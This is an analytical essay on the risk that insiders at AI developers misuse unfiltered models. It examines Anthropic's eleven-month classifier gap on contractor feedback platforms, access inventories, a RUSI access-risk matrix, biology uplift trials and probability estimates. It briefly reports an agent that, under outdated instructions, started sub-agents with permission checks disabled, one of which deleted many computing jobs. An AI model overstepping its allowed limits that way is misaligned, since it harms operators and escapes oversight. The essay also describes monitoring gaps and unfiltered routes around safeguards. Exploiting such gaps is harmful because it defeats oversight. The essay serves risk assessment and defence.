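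Sonnet 5 may also have missed some harmful conversations, and neither account gives its error rate. Anthropic's work on a different detection method suggests that misses are likely. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Zhang and colleagues don't say that this misuse involved biology, so it has no direct bearing on the contractors, but it does show that one detection method can miss serious misuse that another finds.

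An attacker could also have spread her questions over many conversations, none of which looked dangerous. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the steps in developing a bioweapon may look harmless one request at a time. Reviewers would have had to look at all of each contractor's questions over several months together to catch the same pattern. The published accounts don't mention such a step.

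Outsiders have done little to check the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only misalignment and is based on the report itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which concerns a later model, calls for an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind Anthropic's biological ratings and publish conclusions about the risk. For the feedback platforms, that assessor could start with the 757 staff transcripts and the 348 red-teaming transcripts left out of the sample.

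### Anthropic's case that harm is very unlikely

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, someone who wants meaningful help with a bioweapon needs to interact with a model repeatedly over weeks.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that sustained use is probably more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two specific problems, and that a single conversation could solve one of them.

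Which of them is right depends on what the attacker lacks. A CB-1 threat actor has only basic training, so she would probably face many obstacles, and one good answer would leave most of them in place. Anthropic's argument is strong in her case but weaker for a trained microbiologist who needs help with one step. The feedback platforms may have employed some people with such training.

The argument also relies on how people used the platforms, because nothing prevented longer use. Workers averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so many must have spent a lot of time with the models. Short conversations are less reassuring if one person could have returned to the same subject every day.

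Even so, Anthropic's conclusion is probably correct. Very few people want to build such a weapon, fewer still would take a data-labelling job to do it, and the review found no evidence that anyone had. thezvi also thinks Anthropic's current rating of biological risk, low but not negligible, is reasonable for now.

### Contractors who used models outside their assigned work

The second incident involved far fewer people. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had gained access to models they were not assigned to use. According to The Next Web, one was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks, without blocking classifiers for biology.

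Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. thezvi writes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. He agrees that weapons work is unlikely, and would worry more that someone had collected Mythos Preview's answers to train another model.

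The access had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of it only when an outsider reported it. The company then responded quickly, within 90 minutes, but the weeks before the tip matter more for a threat model because an attacker could have used Mythos Preview for about two of them.

These contractors fall between insiders and intruders because they had permission to work with some of Anthropic's models, but not with the ones they reached. An assessment based only on their assigned work would have been wrong about which model they were using and which safeguards applied. SiliconANGLE reported that a group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, which may concern the same events, although The Next Web doesn't connect the two.

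### The corrected February rating

When Anthropic published its February report, the classifiers had been missing from the feedback platforms for about nine months. The company rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its summary of the safeguards behind that rating lists real-time classifiers, work to find and fix jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model weights.

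Almost none of the safeguards in the summary applied to workers on the feedback platforms, apart from whatever refusal training the model had. No classifier screened their messages, so they didn't need a jailbreak to get past one. They were in effect exempt from the classifiers, although Anthropic had not vetted them. They also had no reason to steal the weights, because they could use the model at work.

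In its February report, Anthropic carefully counted the customers it had deliberately exempted from the filters, a little over 10,000 people. It missed the feedback platforms, through which it had accidentally given nearly five times as many people unfiltered access over the eleven months.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered the platforms a source of risk, and it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so readers can't tell whether the company now thinks the risk was slightly higher than it first thought or ten times higher.

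Anthropic was right to correct the February risk rating upward, even though it had found no misuse and said that actual harm was very unlikely. A risk rating should reflect what could have happened given the safeguards in place at the time. A laboratory left unlocked for a year was less secure than its managers believed, even if nothing went missing.

The company wrongly believed that everyone without vetting was behind a classifier. Better tests of the model would not have prevented this mistake, because it was about who had unfiltered access. Much of the February analysis concerns jailbreaks that would let an attacker through the classifiers, but the contractors had no classifier to get through. thezvi writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had literally gone around them.

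### Why Anthropic expects more gaps like this

Anthropic reasonably concludes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The mistake affected 50,000 people for eleven months, which shows that the company's routine checks were not catching mistakes of that kind, and there is no reason to assume it made only one.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives other examples. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which was how the company found out. Nobody had intended any harm, but the incident shows that at least one employee could use powerful models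 unobserved. If someone had quietly asked for help with a weapon instead, there would have been no deletion to alert the company.

In another case, thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that its filters for keeping certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. This had nothing to do with misuse either, but it was the same sort of failure, in which a safeguard had stopped working while people believed it still worked.

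Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most of the remaining ways staff use its most advanced models as agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes controls, still being built in August, that should prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company took these steps after separate incidents in which models acted on their own. These measures could catch some accidental exemptions, but they are designed for agents, and a contractor on a feedback platform can do harm through conversation alone.

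## Listing who has access, to which model, and by what route

Anthropic got its February rating wrong because it was mistaken about who could use its models without filters. A threat model that includes insiders therefore has to start with a list of everyone who can use an unmitigated model. For each person, the developer should record the model version, the safeguards in force, who vetted them, and when their access starts and ends. People with the same model version and safeguards form an *access class*. An assessor can estimate the risk for each class, which would be impractical for thousands of individuals.

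The inventory also needs the route by which each person reaches the model, because classifiers and logging usually belong to the route.

### Five kinds of access

The weakest kind of access is a conversation with the filters on, which is what the public has. Someone trying to misuse the model can attempt one jailbreak after another, but the company may close their account before one works.

With the filters off, a user only has to get past the refusal training. She can rephrase a refused question fifty times and nothing cuts her off. If the same setting also turns off logging, nobody will see those attempts afterwards.

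A helpful-only model answers the first time, without a jailbreak, which matters most for long projects. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, point out that a jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged and that its effect ends with the session. Someone who needs help over several weeks would have to repeat the jailbreak in each session, whereas with a helpful-only model she could carry on where she stopped.

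Fine-tuning lets her train the refusals out of an ordinary version of the model, or add specialist material that the developer left out. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals launched in 2023, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an openly available model on data about malware. Fine-tuning also makes the developer's safety tests less informative, because the developer ran them before she changed the model.

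The inventory should list people who have their own copy of the weights separately from employees who can load the weights only on company machines. Someone with her own copy can use the model on her own hardware, where the developer has no logs and no account to close, and the developer can't take the copy back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. An employee limited to company machines has much less power, since the developer can monitor those machines and withdraw her permission.

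This ranking works only for versions of the same model. Filtered chat access to this year's best model may be more useful to an attacker than a helpful-only model from three years ago, so the list needs separate columns for the model version and the kind of access.

### Six groups of insiders

Research staff usually have the most powerful access, because their work includes fine-tuning models and sometimes handling weights. The developer hires and vets them itself. Developers haven't published how many of their researchers can use helpful-only models or how many can fine-tune.

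Other employees mostly talk to models or run them as agents, but the models may be unavailable outside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic intends to keep Model 2 for internal use only. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. That test doesn't measure help with weapons, and thezvi guesses that Anthropic trained Model 2 for a narrow purpose. Even so, an inventory compiled from a list of products would omit it.

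Data-labelling contractors are the largest group with a published number, at roughly 50,000 on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Outside vendors vetted them. Anthropic requires vendors that handle its data to maintain a security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These terms protect the data, but a vendor could meet all of them and still hire someone who wants to misuse a model.

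Hired red-teamers may be staff, independent experts or vendors' workers, so different organisations may have vetted two people on the same exercise. Some outsiders do similar work without being hired. For example, Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and some of these cover its classifiers. A bounty hunter who finds a way past a classifier has in effect moved from filtered to unfiltered access, so the developer should list the participants even if they started with every filter on.

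Outside evaluators include private organisations and government institutes. Anthropic names METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among those that have tested its models. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK institute assessed 30 models from various developers between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools.

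Employers choose and hire their own evaluators. Anthropic then adds access checks for each user, multifactor authentication and controls that require two parties. External evaluators use an API, and those who are eligible get "zero data retention", which means that Anthropic doesn't store the content. This protects the evaluators' test questions, but it would leave Anthropic with no transcripts to search if an evaluator misused the model. The inventory should therefore state who, if anyone, keeps a record of each evaluator's conversations.

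The last group is partner organisations that developers give access to restricted models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview beyond its launch partners to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Individual security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use selected models for legitimate work, and organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that lets security researchers use more permissive models, and note that it doesn't cover other kinds of testing.

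The inventory has to count people, because a developer that approves an organisation may let it choose which of its staff get accounts. Forty organisations could mean a few hundred people or many thousands. The inventory should also record which filters apply for each subject, since a bank that needs a model to search its code for security holes doesn't need an exemption from the biology classifier.

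### The RUSI matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks, though only for outside evaluators. They wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, with 39 experts taking part in all. The workshops included AI engineers, evaluators, red-teamers, security specialists and policy experts, some of them from the AI companies. The experts developed the report's matrix of access and risk during the workshops, commented on drafts between sessions, and reviewed the paper with other specialists early in 2026.

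Each row of the matrix is a type of access and each column is a type of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The full matrix also has columns for theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The three columns below matter most for insider misuse. "Weaponisation" is the use of a model to do real-world harm, and "lingering access" is access that stays active after the authorised period.

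| Type of access | Weaponisation | Getting past safeguards | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reading its internals | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing its internals | High | High | High |
| System settings | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| Evaluation data and results | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
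| Connected tools and software | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues rank changing a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access overall, which is consistent with fine-tuning's place near the top of the five kinds. They rank asking the model questions among the least dangerous. That is reasonable if the main worry is that someone will steal or tamper with the model, but it is a poor guide to insider misuse, where asking questions may be all an attacker needs to do.

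The top row also combines situations that an inventory has to separate. An evaluator who talks to the public version and one who talks to a helpful-only version are both asking the model questions, and the matrix gives both the same "medium" for weaponisation. Similarly, the list of likely attackers includes insiders as a main threat for tampering and for reconstructing a model's capabilities, but omits them for weaponisation, where it lists only state-sponsored and criminal groups. A developer using the matrix to assess misuse would have to split the top row into at least three rows.

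The authors call the ratings "merely indicative" and the list of risks incomplete, and they warn that some of the threats are hypothetical because companies disclose few incidents. They considered only closed models, whose weights are not public, and only evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out regulators and law enforcement. They want data from real evaluations to replace expert judgement over time. For now the matrix is useful as a checklist of things to ask about, but its ratings are not measurements and should not be added up.

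### Counting people, and how the count goes wrong

Delaney and colleagues propose a simpler set of numbers. A developer would state which roles qualify for each of three types of access to its internal models: querying through an API, fine-tuning, and access to the weights. It would then count the employees and contractors with each type of access, and separately count those who can use versions with reduced filters.

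The separate count of people with access to reduced-filter models is the most useful part, because someone who only asks the model questions would otherwise look harmless. However, "employees and contractors" could leave out evaluators and partners' staff. The counts also need a stated time period. Anthropic's total for its feedback platforms covers everyone who had access at some point over eleven months, and the number on any one day was presumably smaller. An assessor needs the larger figure because everyone it counts had an opportunity for misuse.

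A list that starts from the payroll leaves out everyone who works for a vendor. That omission can be large, as Anthropic's feedback platforms show. Asking vendors for headcounts would help a little, but a vendor may not know which of its workers use which model.

Job titles are also misleading, because they describe the access people should have. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in spring 2026 had been assigned to other models, so an inventory of assignments would have put them in the wrong class. It is better to start from working accounts. The developer can search its systems for every account or key that gets a response with the filters off, then identify the person behind each one. It should immediately investigate any account it can't match to a person. The search should also cover administrators who can switch off filters or approve exemptions, since they can quickly give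 themselves access.

A correct list of account holders can still miss people who have access, because a key works for whoever has it. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in 2026. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A stolen key for a helpful-only model would be much more serious, and the thief would look like an authorised evaluator in the developer's records.

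Listing access by organisation is also too coarse, because teams within one organisation can have different access. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review working only from Anthropic's internal risk report, five days after Anthropic announced employee-like access for a different METR team. A single row for "METR" would misstate the access of one of these groups.

Retired models are easy to leave off the list because nobody is working on them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to include access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Last year's helpful-only snapshot may still add to misuse risk after the public has a better model, because the public model has filters and the snapshot may have none. Developers should delete such snapshots or keep them on the list until public models without filters are as capable.

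Access can also last longer than the task that justified it, as when an evaluation ends or a contractor moves to another project but the account still works. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular checks on who still has access, a checklist for departures, and a search for dormant evaluation accounts. Their real-world example, a folder that a company working for Anthropic had left open to the public, is a different problem and doesn't show how often old accounts stay active. Automatic expiry is still worth having because it takes little effort. Ending access too early is also a safer mistake than ending it too late, because an evaluator who loses access will complain, while nobody complains about access that lasts too long.

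### What tighter access would cost

Outside evaluators' findings are worth little without deep access, because refusals hide what a model can do. This matters because a developer with a long list of insiders may want to shorten it, and outside evaluators look easy to remove. Hurel and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to unmitigated versions where appropriate. They also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that evaluators who see only a model's answers can try only a limited number of inputs and may misjudge why the model behaved as it did.

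Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are covertly working against their developers, argues that tests of the final version shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Its main concern is loss of control over AI. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it is preparing to do this work itself.

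Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. This applies directly to insider misuse. Anthropic's feedback platforms were one such gap, and nobody could have found them by reading the February report. Someone with a company laptop and permission to ask questions might have asked which traffic had no classifier.

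Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore what they find. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

Cutting off evaluators would also barely reduce the number of insiders, since the METR team has only six members. A developer could shorten the list more by starting with its feedback platforms.

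It is better for evaluators to request only the access a particular evaluation needs, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. A team that measures help with biological weapons needs a helpful-only model but probably doesn't need the training code. A team that checks the company's monitoring needs internal tools and logs, but doesn't need to test a model's answers about viruses.

Record-keeping is harder to settle because evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators share responsibility for logging and reviewing sessions, and that evaluators have policies for storing transcripts securely. The evaluator's employer could therefore keep the transcripts and have someone outside the project review them. The developer would have to trust that review, but there would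 be a record of the conversations.

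## Estimating how much harm an insider with access could do

Once a developer has listed its access classes, it can estimate the risk from each one. Delaney and colleagues divide the problem into means, motive and opportunity. An insider has the means if her skills and resources, together with the model's help, are enough to cause the harm. She has a motive if she wants to cause it, and an opportunity if her access would let her do it before anyone noticed. She needs all three, so a developer could try to show only that one is missing. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three anyway, in case one argument fails.

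The proposed confidential annex would contain evidence about insiders' means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on means would come from controlled trials and tests of dangerous knowledge, with public models as the comparison. Breaches of security rules would count as evidence of motive even with no sign of malice. The evidence on opportunity would include the developer's limits on how much one person can ask the model and a list of actions that need a second person's approval. In some of the developer's tests, the person playing the insider would have the help of a foreign intelligence service.

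Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from means to weaken first, because models keep improving. It has already weakened at Anthropic, which now treats its best models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when the developer keeps trying to break its own controls, since a control can fail in ways nobody foresaw.

Delaney and colleagues think motive will matter most in the long run. Their reasoning is mainly about AI systems, which may become capable enough to get around any control, so that only their intentions would keep people safe. This reasoning applies poorly to human insiders, because a developer can't put an employee through thousands of staged temptations and retrain them if they fail, as it can with a model. For people, opportunity seems a more reliable basis for an estimate, because a developer can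 at least check whether its logs are running.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Delaney and colleagues judge an insider's means by marginal risk. An assessor estimates the insider's chance of success with the internal model, then subtracts her chance with the public models and other tools she could use at home, though this baseline is difficult to choose.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, which is a fixed baseline. Delaney and colleagues compare an internal model with today's public models, so their baseline changes with every public release. In a hypothetical example, an insider's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with the 2023 tools, 4 in 1,000 with this year's public model and 5 in 1,000 with the internal model. Her marginal risk is 4 in 1,000 against the 2023 tools but only 1 in 1,000 against the public model. If improvements to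 both models next year raise her chance of success by the same amount, her marginal risk against the public model stays at 1 in 1,000 even though she is more likely to succeed.

Taken literally, a moving baseline would let a developer lower its estimate of the marginal risk from insiders by releasing a model recklessly. If the developer gave everyone its most dangerous model without filters, internal use of that model would add no marginal risk.

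thezvi has a related objection. Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they could already make them. He replies that making a task much easier still matters, even for someone who could have done it anyway. The same goes for a trained insider. He also welcomes the fact that Anthropic's August report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which seems the right answer to most of these problems. The marginal figure helps a developer decide whether to restrict an internal model, and the absolute figure shows whether the overall danger is growing.

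The baseline must also be the public model with its safeguards in place. According to Anthropic, when a request triggers the new biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, a Claude Opus model answers instead. An insider without those classifiers still gets answers from the stronger model. For advanced biology, the fair comparison is therefore between Mythos 5 and a filtered Opus model, even though Anthropic sells a version of Mythos 5 to the public.

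### Models that only insiders have

Some insiders also use models that have no public version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's index of general capability, with wide error bars. thezvi equates that to about a month of progress, though he suspects the figure is too low. A one-month lead would give an insider little that she couldn't get by waiting.

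But Model 2 has not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, so the small gap in general capability is weak evidence of how much it would help with a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told the outlet that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

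By November 2026 the gap seemed wider. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones but did not quantify the difference. There is also public evidence, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

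Mills also reports rapid advances in cybersecurity, and an unreleased model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. An employee who wanted to attack a company might be able to use such a model before defenders elsewhere had anything as good, so the marginal risk from insiders may be large for some cyberattacks. That risk is little guide to the risk in biology, so an assessor needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

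According to Mills, people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. That would keep the public from misusing those models. But the public baseline would stay the same while internal models kept improving, so the marginal risk from each insider would grow. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

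### What the uplift trials measured

Delaney and colleagues cite three studies as examples of how to measure uplift, two of them from 2026. In one of the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

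Twelve participants used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol from each of the two model groups had two critical failures. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task as an agent, without a human partner, and its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures.

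This is close to the comparison needed to assess insider risk, because one group used a version that only insiders had and another used a model that was already public. The group with the insiders' version made about a third fewer fatal errors. However, the groups were small, and in an earlier trial participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three. A difference of one or two errors may therefore be partly due to the conditions or to chance. The trial also tested only written protocols, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

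In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied that gap in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, though they presumably kept their refusal training.

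Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

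So few people finished that the main result is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also spared participants from buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

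*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Together, this study and the laboratory trial suggest that models helped novices much more with knowledge than with hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

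thezvi isn't very worried by a 1.4-fold improvement. He would worry about a tenfold one, or about models that let people do things they otherwise couldn't do at all. For a complete novice, that seems right.

### What the trials leave out about a skilled insider

The same relative uplift raises the chance of success by more for someone who starts out competent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of completing some laboratory task and an experienced scientist has a 40% chance. A 1.4-fold improvement takes the novice to 7% and the scientist to 56%, so the scientist gains eight times as many percentage points.

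The uplift may differ, though, and the evidence is mixed. In tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model helped people more if they already knew more. Tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest a reason. The model made confident mistakes, which users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch and others carried forward. In the Mythos Preview trial, four errors would have caused a biologist who couldn't find them to fail, but a specialist who spotted them on a first reading would have had a much more useful document.

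On the other hand, a model can make specialist knowledge less necessary. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Five or six pairs are too few to settle the matter, and even the generalists had PhDs in biology.

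Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when paired with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well. An insider who works with language models all day, such as an engineer, would be much better at this, although she may have no wet-lab experience. A biologist hired as a red-teamer might have both skills.

Access also tends to go to people with the relevant skill. For example, outside testers who use Anthropic's models with reduced cyber safeguards are chosen because they understand hacking. An average over all users would therefore understate how capable the people with this access are.

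The closest published test of what insiders could do comes from the Mythos 5.1 evaluation. For the first time, Anthropic had its in-house STEM fellows try to design an agent capable of mass harm, generally using a helpful-only version of the model. The model contributed a lot to the design, but the plans had significant gaps and graders rated them only marginally feasible. The fellows also said they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. These results are mildly reassuring about similar scientists with little time and no laboratory.

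None of these trials gave an experienced laboratory scientist an unfiltered model, a working laboratory and several months, so an assessor has to rely on expert judgement. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It nevertheless places the model below its threshold for new weapons, because a model crosses that threshold only if it can substitute for scarce human experts. A skilled insider may not need a substitute for an expert, so a model below the threshold might still help her considerably.

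### How many insiders might intend harm

The expected number of insiders who intend serious harm grows in proportion to the number of people with access. If N people have access, a share p intend serious harm, and vetting removes a fraction s of those who do, the expected number left is N × p × (1 − s).

Every value of p below is invented. If p is 1 in 100,000 and there is no vetting, the expected number of people who intend harm is 0.5 in a group of 50,000, roughly the number of people on Anthropic's feedback platforms. The chance of at least one is about 39%, because the chance that none of them intends harm is 0.99999^50,000, or about 61%. In a group of 500, the expected number is 0.005 and the chance of at least one is about 0.5%.

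| Invented share who intend harm (p) | Chance of at least one among 50,000 | Chance of at least one among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.05% |

Vetting that removed half of the dangerous people would lower the 39% to about 22%, but it would also turn away some harmless applicants. Cutting the group to 5,000 people instead would lower it to about 5%. For a large, loosely vetted group, reducing the number of people with unfiltered access is probably easier than improving the vetting.

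The table also shows how little anyone can conclude without knowing p, which nobody knows. Surveys can't measure it, because people who plan mass murder are too rare for a survey to find and don't disclose their plans. "Intend harm" is also vague, since it could cover both someone who asks one malicious question in a bad week and someone with a settled plan.

Data on misuse by the public doesn't give a rate that anyone could apply to employees. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but for violations of every kind, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven types of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which shows only that p is above zero among outsiders who use the model.

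A clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. By a standard statistical rule, finding no cases among N people rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in N. If a perfect review of all 50,000 contractors found nobody who intended harm, it would rule out only rates above about 6 in 100,000, which is six times the middle value in the table. The same result among 500 employees would rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000, which were already implausible.

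### Attackers who apply for the job

The calculation works only if the people with access are a representative sample of some larger population, which they aren't if attackers apply for the job to get access. Anthropic has acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

An assessor can add these people separately by multiplying the number of attackers who apply by their chance of being hired. If two attackers applied to a vendor that hired a quarter of its applicants, they would add 0.5 to the expected number of attackers, doubling the 0.5 expected by chance among the 50,000 contractors. If two applied for staff jobs with a 1 in 100 chance of success, they would add 0.02, which is four times the 0.005 expected by chance among 500 staff. Deliberate applicants can therefore make up most of the risk in small groups.

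Reducing the number of people with access does little to stop attackers who seek a job in order to get it. A vendor that cut its workforce from 50,000 to 5,000 but still hired almost anyone would remain nearly as easy to infiltrate. Vetting helps more, although an attacker who has prepared for it will probably get through more often than someone with a grudge and no plan. A check on the first day also can't identify an employee who becomes embittered two years later.

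### From intent to harm

Most people who intend harm never carry it out. To estimate the risk, an assessor multiplies the expected number of dangerous people by three probabilities: that such a person tries to use the model for their plan, that the plan would succeed if nobody intervened, and that nobody intervenes.

This example uses three invented figures for the 0.5 people expected among the 50,000 contractors: a 1 in 5 chance of an attempt, a 1 in 50 chance of success, and, with the logs off, a 9 in 10 chance of going undetected. The risk is then 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. If working logs and regular review lowered the chance of going undetected to 3 in 10, the risk would fall to about 1 in 1,700. Review can help even after the model has answered, because building a weapon takes much longer than asking about one.

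The marginal risk from an insider's access depends on how much that access raises her chance of success. If she would have had a 1 in 100 chance with public tools, about half of the 1 in 560 risk would exist without her access at work.

It is safer to estimate the risk separately for each level of skill, because averages can obscure who poses it. An average 1 in 50 chance of success could mean that everyone has that chance, or that one person in ten is a trained biologist with a 1 in 5 chance and the rest have none. In the second case, removing the filters for everyone else adds no risk, and taking the biologists off the platform removes all of it. Skilled people may also be better at avoiding detection, in which case multiplying the average chance of success by the average chance of avoiding detection would give too low a figure.

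Multiplying many guessed probabilities together also tends to produce a small, reassuring number. Anthropic's August report does this for new weapons made by well-resourced groups, and thezvi sets out its figures. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The product ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group, a 400-fold difference.

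thezvi considers several of the inputs too low. He also points out that the chance of success must depend on how much the AI helps, which is the very thing the assessment is trying to establish. And he objects to calling 1 in 50 per decade a high-end estimate for the total when the inputs are this uncertain. An assessment of insiders built the same way should publish the whole range and say which inputs are guesses. Delaney and colleagues likewise regard false precision as worse than open uncertainty.

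Anthropic writes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. On that scale, even a 1 in 10,000 annual chance would be worth billions of dollars to prevent.

### When insiders outweigh outsiders

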